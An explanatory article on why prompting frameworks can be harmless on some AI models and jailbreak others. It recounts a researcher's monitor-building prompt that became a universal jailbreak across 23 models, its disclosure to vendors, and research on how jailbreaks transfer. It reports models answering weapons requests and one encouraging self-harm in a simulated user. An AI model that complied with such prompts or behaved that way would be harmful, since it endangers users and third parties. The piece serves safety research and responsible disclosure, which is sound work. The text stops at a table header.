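# Publishing prompting frameworks that are safe on some AI models and harmful on others

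## Prompting frameworks, safeguards and costs to others

A prompting framework is reusable text that an author publishes for other people to give to a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The text a person supplies is called a prompt. A framework may be a single sentence, a page describing a role, a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) or a file of instructions for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Many frameworks are model-agnostic, meaning their authors write them for use with models from any vendor (a company that develops a model and offers it for use or download).

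The same framework can have very different effects on different models. If a user combines it with a harmful request, a well-protected model still refuses, while a less protected one complies. The author may have tested the framework only on the well-protected model, and other people bear most of the harm from the less protected one.

### Three everyday frameworks

A role template gives the model a part to play. The developer Fatih Kadir Akın started one of the largest public collections, a list of prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. According to prompts.chat's *The History of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, the list has since gathered more than 142,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and anyone may copy or change it without restriction. One entry has the model act as a JavaScript console and reply with what a real console would display, "and nothing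 else".

A reasoning template changes how the model works towards an answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. An OpenAI model of the time then solved 78.7% of the problems in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, up from 17.7%. Google's PaLM went from 25.5% to 66.1% with the same sentence. The researchers tested 17 models and used the same sentence for every task, but it did not improve results on commonsense questions.

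The third example is the instruction file for coding agents. A programmer adds a file named AGENTS.md to a software project, listing the commands that build and test the code and the style that contributors should follow. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to its website. The file affects what an agent does as well as what it writes, because the agent will try to run the test commands in it.

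Authors have good reasons to write for any model. Every vendor's model accepts plain language, so supporting another one takes no extra work and brings more readers. prompts.chat advertises that its library "Works with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, and more". In a shared software project, contributors may use different agents, and a single file saves them from maintaining one for each. AGENTS.md's developers, who worked on several competing coding products, chose a common name and format for that reason.

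A framework that runs on every model can still have different effects on different models, even where safety plays no part. By 2025, telling a model to think step by step had lost much of its value. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction brought modest average gains on ordinary models. On models that already reason before answering, it brought only marginal gains and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models in which expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made results worse.

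Published prompts also spread beyond their authors' reach. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,500 unique prompts from software on GitHub. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier sample of 24,800 prompts from 92 repositories and found that about 10% were exact duplicates, some in different repositories. It also notes that GitHub has tools for checking the quality of code before a project accepts it, but no equivalent for prompts. An author who later corrects a framework therefore leaves copies in other repositories unchanged.

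### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Each one sometimes fails, so vendors use several together, an approach they call defence in depth.

Safety training is the innermost layer. The vendor uses examples and human ratings to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model tends to decline dangerous requests. Most vendors add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that this method is limited because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. A new framework may use wording for which the vendor had no example.

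Filters around the model, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, scan incoming requests and outgoing answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from the vendor Anthropic, reports that in the company's tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time once its first generation of filters was added. Those filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and led to slightly more refusals of harmless questions. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs.

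Filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably benign. A harmless framework for debugging code may therefore fail on a strictly filtered model and work on a looser one, and its author may take the looser model for the better product.

The outermost layer of safeguards is control over accounts. Vendors decide who may use a model, look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. This monitoring often works after the fact, so it may not stop the first harmful answer but can stop later ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that enforcement sometimes hinders useful safety research.

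Because of these layers, the same text can produce opposite results. On a hosted service, a role template followed by a harmful request has to pass the input filter, the model's own training and then the output filter, and it leaves a record that the vendor can examine later. Vendors differ widely in which safeguards they apply, and one with weaker training or no filters has fewer chances to stop the exchange. Even the full set of safeguards is imperfect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a shorter update to the same series, reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

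Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lose most of this protection. When a user runs one on a private computer, the vendor cannot filter inputs or outputs, see the conversation or close the user's account. The safety training remains because it is stored in the parameters, but a user with some skill can remove it by training the model further. When OpenAI released two such models, it wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add protections or revoke access after release, and that businesses might have to rebuild the safeguards of its hosted products themselves. A vendor can also fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas people who have downloaded a model may never install the new version.

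A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters and monitoring, so these models are not always less protected than closed ones. Because the same model may have several safeguards on a website and none on a laptop, its name alone is not enough to predict how it will respond to a framework.

### Jailbreaks, transfer and the vocabulary of flaws

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because this definition depends on the prompt's effect, a framework written for teaching or research can be a jailbreak regardless of its author's purpose. The same text may be a jailbreak for one vendor's model and an ordinary prompt for another's.

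Jailbreaks differ in breadth. Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which unlock only borderline behaviour that the filters are set to block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, and in practice is a template into which a user can put many different harmful requests. Breadth is a particular concern for prompting frameworks because their authors design them to be reused with whatever task the reader brings.

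A prompt transfers when it works on a model it wasn't written for. Transfer is separate from universality, since a universal jailbreak might work on only one model, and a prompt that transfers to ten models might unlock only one behaviour on each. The words are easy to confuse because *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, calls a flaw "universal" when it can affect many systems at once.

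The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fully answers. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed per request, because repeated attempts can raise it sharply. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a rate of 6.7% for single attempts becomes about 50% for ten. The calculation is only illustrative, because real attackers learn from their failures and their attempts are therefore not independent.

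Four further terms come from reporting. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a written or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. It is the broadest term and requires neither malice nor damage. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers call these conditions hazards, while security professionals call them vulnerabilities when discussing threats to software.

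When a researcher's test shows that a role template reliably draws dangerous instructions from one vendor's model, the researcher has found a flaw. A safety engineer might file it as a hazard, and a security team might file it as a vulnerability. If a member of the public follows the instructions and someone is hurt, that is an incident. The choice of term affects where the problem can be reported, because some channels accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents.

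### Who gains and who pays

Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose the action behind it. In *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling gives pollution as the traditional example. A factory owner weighs production costs against profit but leaves out the cost to neighbours. The cost to society is then higher than the cost to the owner, and the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay the full cost. Helbling uses research as an example of a benefit to others. Other people build on a company's discoveries without paying for them, so companies do too little research.

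Publishing a framework can both benefit and harm people other than its author. Here *b* is the author's own benefit, such as readers, reputation or income, and *c* is what the author gives up, mostly time. *B* is the benefit to everyone else, and *H* is the harm to them. An author who considers only private interests publishes when *b* is greater than *c*. Publication leaves people as a whole better off when *b* + *B* is greater than *c* + *H*. An author may therefore publish a popular framework that does more harm than good, or leave a useful one unpublished because they would gain nothing from it.

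*H* falls on two groups. Users of a weaker model may receive dangerous advice or lose data to an agent that acts without asking. Third parties, such as the target of a fraud or a cyberattack, may be harmed even if they have never used an AI model. An author who works with a well-protected model sees none of this harm because the model's safeguards prevent it.

Publishing a framework also benefits others. People who cannot write a good prompt can copy one, and free licences allow others to translate and adapt it. A framework that exposes a weakness may also lead developers to fix it. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their own systems, and that outsiders bring different knowledge, independence and speed. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the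 technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The case also shows that the people able to fix a flaw can learn of it without the working prompt becoming public.

Economists have two classic remedies for externalities, and neither fits easily here. A tax equal to the harm requires someone to measure that harm. A bargain between the parties requires, according to Helbling, clear property rights, low negotiation costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. A framework's author does not know which models readers will use, and the person harmed rarely knows which text played a part. Even finding the author can be difficult. Only five of the 67 prompt collections that Li and colleagues examined gave any indication of who had written the prompts.

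Unlike factory smoke, a framework does harm only when a user applies it and a vendor's safeguards fail, so the comparison with pollution is limited. *H* therefore measures the harm that follows from publication, not the author's share of the blame.

### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

The harm comes about in two ways, which require different estimates and precautions. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between risks from malfunctions and risks from malicious use.

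A framework can accidentally harm people who use it in good faith. For example, someone might copy a template that tells the model to play a doctor who never breaks character, and use it with whatever model came with their phone or office subscription. When the user describes an emergency, one model might drop the role while another stays in it and recommends a dose. Instruction files can cause similar accidents. A line telling agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation is convenient when the agent works on a disposable copy of a project, but dangerous when a different agent has access to the only copy. Such users did not choose their model for its weaknesses and may not know that it has any. The expected harm depends on how many people use the framework with each model and how often it fails on that model.

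Market shares matter much less when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker can try the framework on several models and keep the one that complies. The result therefore depends largely on the least protected model capable of the task. Downloaded models are attractive to attackers because no vendor monitors their use and attempts are unlimited.

A precaution that reduces one kind of harm, accidental or deliberate, can be useless against the other or make it worse. For example, a note that a framework is unsafe on a certain model helps ordinary readers choose a different model, but an attacker can learn from it which model to use.

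## A research prompt that worked as a jailbreak on several vendors' models

In September 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, found that a prompt he had written to help detect misbehaving AI agents was also a universal jailbreak. With small changes, none specific to a particular model, it drew dangerous answers from several vendors' models. He had planned to open-source the tool that contained the prompt. Instead he spent much of the following year testing the prompt, trying to report it and deciding how much to make public.

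### From research tool to jailbreak

Barton-Cooper was working on monitors, which are programs that watch an AI agent's actions for signs that it is secretly working against its users. To train them he needed realistic records of agents behaving very badly, so in August 2025 he built a pipeline called STRIDE to produce artificial ones. One model wrote a complete transcript of a misbehaving agent, a second judged how realistic it was, and the pipeline used that feedback to improve the transcript.

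On 9 September he began to wonder what someone with bad intentions could do with the first model's prompt, and that afternoon he pasted it into an ordinary chat window. After minor changes he had a template that took any request and returned detailed harmful information. He needed two to three hours to make the template reliable on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He later searched the literature and found that the prompt combined techniques others had already documented.

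Each feature that made the prompt an effective jailbreak began as an engineering decision to make the pipeline work. Barton-Cooper advises researchers who build tools for drawing out bad behaviour to ask, before releasing a tool, how many changes would turn it into a jailbreak. His advice covers test suites and data generators as well as prompts.

The case is weaker evidence about everyday frameworks, because STRIDE's prompt was meant to make models write about serious misconduct, unlike a template for debugging code or planning lessons. The case shows that an author can make a universal jailbreak by accident, but not how often that happens.

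### Testing the template on 23 models

For the main test, Barton-Cooper used ClearHarm, a set of 179 dangerous requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) say they built it because older test sets contained many requests that a model might reasonably answer. Some concerned medical advice or extreme political opinions, which vendors restrict to different degrees. Others became acceptable if the user deleted a single word. The ClearHarm requests are meant to be useful only for causing harm, so a model should refuse them whatever the wording or context.

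Barton-Cooper sent these requests to 23 models from seven vendors: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Z.ai. He did not test OpenAI's models. Each model received every request twice, once directly and once inside the template. Where the vendor's interface allowed it, he ran the test both with reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers) set to high and with reasoning off or at its minimum. Nineteen models were tested at both settings, two only with high reasoning, and two only with reasoning off or at its minimum.

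Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers using StrongREJECT, a published guide that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how specifically and convincingly it fulfils the harmful request. Barton-Cooper counted only a perfect 1 as a success. An answer that gave away part of a dangerous procedure therefore counted as a failure, so a model with a low success rate may still have written harmful answers.

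Without reasoning, 17 of 21 models gave at least one fully harmful answer. With reasoning, 15 of 21 did. The nine weakest models complied with between 84% and 100% of the requests, while the recent Anthropic models complied with none. Some of the sharpest contrasts were between models from the same vendor:

| Vendor | Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
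| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | About 100% | Not tested |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |

An author who had tried the template only on Claude Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to worry, because it made that model more cautious. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked directly, nearly always noting that the information was well-documented public knowledge, and answered none inside the template. Models from Google, SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI also answered some of the direct requests, so vendors disagree about which requests to refuse, even among those that Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to be beyond dispute.

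Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all 179 ClearHarm requests in full inside the template, although it could evidently label such requests as dangerous. Hollinsworth and colleagues had used the same model to draft ClearHarm, asking it to propose kinds of requests that a model should refuse and then to write examples.

### What reasoning and filters changed

Reasoning protected the Kimi models, cutting the success rate on Kimi K2.5 by three quarters. In at least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning texts, the model explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Kimi K2.5 still answered 42 requests with reasoning on. In those cases it wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning as it otherwise did, and some of that reasoning included the argument that the information was already public.

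Reasoning did not help on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and in some respects made matters worse. The available summaries of their reasoning suggest that these models accepted the template at once and used the extra text to plan a more detailed harmful answer. Gemini 3 and 3.1 models were more resistant with reasoning on, though far from immune. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks with reasoning off and 19 with it on. A framework's author who tests a model in only one setting therefore cannot assume that the result holds in the other, or predict whether the model will be more or less resistant there.

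Filters account for part of the difference between vendors. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, had no filter and complied almost every time. Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1 returned an empty response to 114 of the 179 templated requests with reasoning off and to all 179 with it on. This suggests that Meta blocks these requests automatically and may also monitor the model's reasoning. SpaceXAI's filters blocked 30% to 41% of the direct requests but none of the templated ones, so any refusal of a templated request had to come from the model.

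Empty responses are an imperfect sign of a filter, because a vendor can program its filter to return a short written refusal instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty response and still gave no harmful answers. Its safety training may have been enough, or a filter may have returned written refusals, and a tester outside the company cannot easily tell which.

The template worked best on requests about cyberattacks. Across all the models and settings, 47% of them succeeded, compared with 37% of requests in the other categories combined. Barton-Cooper finds this particularly concerning because an attacker needs no laboratory or specialist equipment to act on the answers.

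He also tested a version of the prompt altered to work against the user. When he placed it before ordinary messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged a simulated user who had just lost their job to self-harm, and continued to do so over several turns. A real user in that position would not have asked for anything harmful and might never see the prompt that caused the answer. Someone building a chatbot on a vulnerable model could add such a prompt deliberately.

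### How far to trust the numbers

The test used one template, so it does not rank the models' safety in general. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, for example, gave only one harmful answer to Barton-Cooper's template, and that answer was only partly complete. But in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found hundreds of other universal jailbreaks that worked on the same model. A model can resist one prompt, by chance or because its vendor blocked it, while many similar prompts still work.

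The main results also come from a single run, in which each model had one chance at each request in each setting. Zero successes in 179 attempts is strong evidence that the success rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of up to about 1.7% would still be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. At that upper limit, an attacker who tried the same request ten times would succeed at least once about 15% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but it would take more runs to establish that.

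The grading adds further uncertainty. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a convincing recipe can be wrong. For each combination of model and setting with any successes, Barton-Cooper had a coding agent check that at least one was clear and complete, and one subject expert reviewed a subset of the answers. Neither check shows that most of the answers would work in practice. Automated judges can also miss jailbreaks. The one Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human graders recognised, though it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures.

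These weaknesses matter most for small differences between models. They are very unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and zero, which is the finding relevant to whether to publish.

### Who heard about the flaw and what they did

Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak in September 2025, wherever he could find a way to. He and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describe the experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), an essay that calls for better reporting systems. They write that they often had to approach personal contacts inside the companies before the right team would look at a finding.

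The clearest record is of SpaceXAI, whose bug bounty programme excludes problems with model behaviour and refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI's models nevertheless improved. Grok 4 had been among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025, but in later tests the company's models mostly resisted the template. A biological risk flag now often appeared in their visible reasoning just before a refusal. The company may have strengthened its safeguards because of the report or for other reasons, and it has not confirmed a fix. Researchers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the flaw is still open, so they don't know when it would be safe to publish.

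Google also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but could not describe the method that produced it. Google later released Gemini 3 and 3.1 models on which the template still worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted it much better, but still gave several fully harmful answers with reasoning off.

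Anthropic had a formal channel for reports, a reward programme that covers jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from discussing flaws without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI runs a similar programme. Such terms leave it unclear whether someone who reports a prompt that works on several vendors' models may warn the other vendors. All three newer Anthropic models in the test resisted the template. Barton-Cooper attributes this to general improvements in safety training and filters rather than a fix for his prompt.

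Meta excludes jailbreaks from its programme too. Its hosted Muse Spark 1.1 blocked the template, but that doesn't protect copies of Llama 4 Maverick that people have already downloaded.

The other three vendors, all Chinese, publish open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more resistant than earlier open models. The template worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models tested, including V4-Pro, which the company released after Barton-Cooper started making reports. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of V4-Pro, FAR.AI warns that people can keep misusing a shared prompt indefinitely. An embargo that ends when vendors release a fix would still leave downloaded copies exposed.

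### Publishing the results without the template

In the second half of 2026, about a year after the discovery, Barton-Cooper published his test results and a general description of the prompt. He named the broad types of technique it used but withheld its text and how he had combined the techniques. He also wrote a fuller private report, which AI companies and government AI security institutes can request.

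He was unsure how much detail was safe to publish. He thought publishing the results would raise awareness of the problem and give vendors a reason to improve. He had tried to warn vendors first, every technique in the prompt was already in print, and FAR.AI had just published its leaderboard with a similar amount of detail. But he recognised that a determined attacker might reconstruct something similar, and that naming the weakest models shows attackers which ones to target.

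The fact that the prompt contained no new techniques supports Barton-Cooper's argument less than he suggests, because someone can know the techniques without knowing which ones work together. He removed the prompt's six components one at a time and repeated the test on a selection of models with reasoning off. Removing one component cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of requests without it. Removing another, which he had expected to matter, made no difference. If he could not predict which components mattered, a reader with a list of published techniques could not either.

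Results from Timm and colleagues give some idea of how much such knowledge helps. When they combined mostly public techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 18 (2%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 of 500 (46%) on Gemini. The tester's selection raised the success rates with almost no new techniques. A detailed account of a successful combination would pass on some of that experience to people who lack it.

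On the same two models, however, the random search cost only about $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak, so an attacker who can run such a search would save little by reading a description of the prompt. The template itself is more dangerous when used by someone who can't run a search, because it requires no technical skill and no adjustment for each model. This supports Barton-Cooper's decision to describe the prompt in general terms and keep its text private.

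A well-known jailbreaker independently developed a prompt with similar techniques that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and published it shortly after Barton-Cooper made his. Withholding one template does not stop other people from finding similar ones, but it avoids giving attackers a version that someone has already refined and tested on 23 models.

Because the template is withheld, outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment or check whether a newer model resists the same prompt. They have to rely on Barton-Cooper's figures, or on testers who have seen the private report. Much of the supporting evidence comes from people connected to one another. FAR.AI produced both ClearHarm and the leaderboard, and its head wrote the essay on disclosure with Barton-Cooper. An independent group with private access to the template could determine whether the results hold.

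## Why a prompt carries over from one model to another

Barton-Cooper's template worked on models that different companies had trained separately. Researchers had known of such transfer since 2023, when Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of mostly meaningless characters that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The search needed access to a model's parameters, so they ran it on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The strings, known as adversarial suffixes, also worked on closed models that they had not used in the search. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports success rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. The result depended on how the researchers prepared the suffix. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) puts the effect at around 24%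 across four commercial models for a suffix optimised on Vicuna alone.

These figures are out of date, since Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a talk that such suffixes no longer work well on most models. After the original finding, nobody could explain why a string fitted to one model should affect another, or predict when it would. The cause might have been a quirk of safety training, a resemblance between models of the same family, or something more basic about how models learn.

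### Strength and similarity as predictors

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, which each of its layers then revises. The numbers at a given layer are the model's representation of the prompt. Prompts that the model treats as alike have similar representations, so a representation works like a position on a map. Two requests for soup recipes lie close together, while a request to debug code lies further away. Each model has its own map, and prompts that are close together in one model may be further apart in another.

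In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models with similar maps are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, the guide that Barton-Cooper also used.

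A prompt's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores. The prompt counted as a success if at least one score was 0.5 or higher. A prompt that produced one complete harmful answer and nine refusals therefore had a strength of only 0.1 but still counted as a success.

To compare the maps, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 nearest others. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the sets of neighbour links on two models' maps, the similarity of the models is

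|*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|,

the number of links found on both maps divided by the number found on either. Identical maps would score 1, but scores above 0.5 were rare.

The researchers compared all 380 source-target pairs among the 20 models, measuring how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it succeeded on the target. Strength predicted success better when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, however, so a low similarity score does not guarantee safety. Angell described the overall correlation as loose, though it was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

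An audience member at Angell's talk questioned the use of harmless prompts, because a model's map of harmless text would be almost the same before and after safety training, even though the training would make it refuse harmful requests it had previously answered. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that finding any correlation on harmless text made the result stronger. All 20 models had received safety training, so the study does not cover open-weight models whose safety training has been removed by users.

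### Training on another model's answers

Similar models might share jailbreaks for a reason other than their similarity, such as common training data. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of models more similar using distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". Each pair combined two model families. In the largest pair, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

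The students trained on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added 5,120 refusals that the students themselves had written, because further training without them can make a model stop refusing. The training data included no teacher responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. So did new suffixes that the researchers optimised on the students, although according to Angell the gain was marginal in the smallest pair and much greater in the larger ones. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, the experiment is better evidence than the correlation that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, but training on a teacher's answers may change other things too.

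Vendors often train models on the output of other models. The experiment suggests that a model trained this way may come to share weaknesses with the model whose answers it learned from, even if all those answers are harmless. It is much less clear that it also acquires the other model's safeguards. When Angell's team left out the refusals, the student's safety training broke down. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes a similar loss in training meant to prevent jailbreaks, and cites experiments in which three forms of distillation all weakened safeguards.

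Resistance can sometimes pass to a student as well. One well-known persona prompt worked on almost every request to Qwen 2.5 7B, but the model began to refuse after it trained on Llama 3.1's answers. Angell offered this only as an interesting example, since it happened with one prompt. Other hidden traits also pass unevenly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students gained benchmark knowledge from their teachers even when they trained only on number sequences, but a secret trigger that made a teacher refuse passed only weakly through the teacher's written output.

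A student model may interpret prompts much as its teacher does but refuse less often. An author who tested a framework only on the teacher could then conclude that it was safe, even though it would lead the student to produce harmful output. None of these studies tested that case with a published framework, so it remains an inference.

The connection between models is closer when a company trains an open-weight model further for its own product. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models derived from Llama 2 7B Chat. Its predictor used only the original model's representations, and its accuracy was around 75% or more in predicting whether a jailbreak would transfer to a derived model it had not been trained on. A problem in a popular open-weight model is therefore likely to affect other companies' products built on it.

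### Persona prompts and ciphers

In 2026, Angell and colleagues presented a revised version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It found that prompts that give the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts that disguise a request in a cipher. The researchers suggest that natural-language attacks exploit the way many models represent meaning, whereas a cipher depends on peculiarities of one model. A cipher can also fail because the model misreads the request and gives a useless answer.

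Prompting frameworks are mostly ordinary language, and many assign a role. If the explanation is right, a framework that weakens one model's safeguards is the kind of prompt most likely to weaken another's. The plain wording that makes it work on every vendor's model would also make the harm carry over, as happened with Barton-Cooper's template. This too is an inference, because the researchers tested prompts designed as jailbreaks. Their results don't suggest that an ordinary role template weakens any model's safeguards.

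### Why image jailbreaks did not transfer

Some attacks hardly transfer. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They could alter an image so that it jailbroke the model they were attacking, but the same image rarely worked on others. Rando and colleagues separately reported the same failure that year.

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by where an attack enters the model. Suppose one network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), and then into an output *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its representations in other coordinates, as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), with the weights *Qᵀw* to match. An attacker who changes the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount. An attacker who instead adds a disturbance δ directly to each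 network's representation changes the first output by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · (*Q*δ), which are equal only if the coordinates happen to align.

A disturbance that works on one network seldom works on another. If the second network's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's, the most effective disturbance for the first network has an effect on the second that averages about √(2/(π*H*)) of its original size, where *H* is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a common number for a small language model, that is about 1.2%, and the disturbance is as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as the right one.

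All language models take text as input, but an image passes through a converter specific to each model, so altering an image is more like disturbing the model's representation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, centres on this contrast. In one experiment, the researchers fed language models optimised lists of numbers in place of words. These lists jailbroke the models they were optimised on but almost never worked on others. Text suffixes transferred when tested on vision-language models without any image, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the model. They tended to work better on models built around the same language model as the one attacked.

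This is compatible with Angell's finding, even though one team attributes transfer to shared representations and the other says that representations are particular to each model. Angell's measure counts only which prompts are neighbours, and two models can agree on that while storing the information in different coordinates. Rotating a map, similarly, changes every coordinate on it but leaves the same towns next to each other. A prompting framework reaches every model as text, so the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer is no reason to expect that a framework's effects will stay with one model.

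### How a prompt moves a request away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what a successful suffix does inside a model. On each of four small open-weight models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. They also calculated each model's refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful prompts minus the average representation of harmless ones. Moving a representation along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it the opposite way makes the model less likely to refuse.

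Suffixes transferred more often when the question's representation started less far along the refusal direction, and when the suffix pushed it strongly in the opposite direction. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction were less strongly associated with transfer, and the strength of the association varied by model. Similarity of meaning between two questions explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix found for one would work on the other.

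These results help to explain why a strong jailbreak transfers well to other models. A prompt that moves a request just outside one model's refusal region may leave it inside another's, whereas a prompt that moves it further leaves more room for differences between models. The results also show that transfer depends on the request as well as on the prompt and the model. A framework that is safe with the requests that models refuse most firmly could still be unsafe with others.

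Suffixes are gibberish, so the findings may not fully apply to readable frameworks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, give some reason to think the mechanism is more general. They extracted a direction in the model's representations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective, which suggests that the classes work similarly inside the model.

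### The same training, but different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training do not share nearly all of their jailbreaks, although this would be expected if similar models share jailbreaks. The researchers used models with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 collections of text from which the models first learned language. Each collection was used for three pretraining runs, which differed only in the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the text. The researchers then put each pretrained model through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models, each of which answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

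| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
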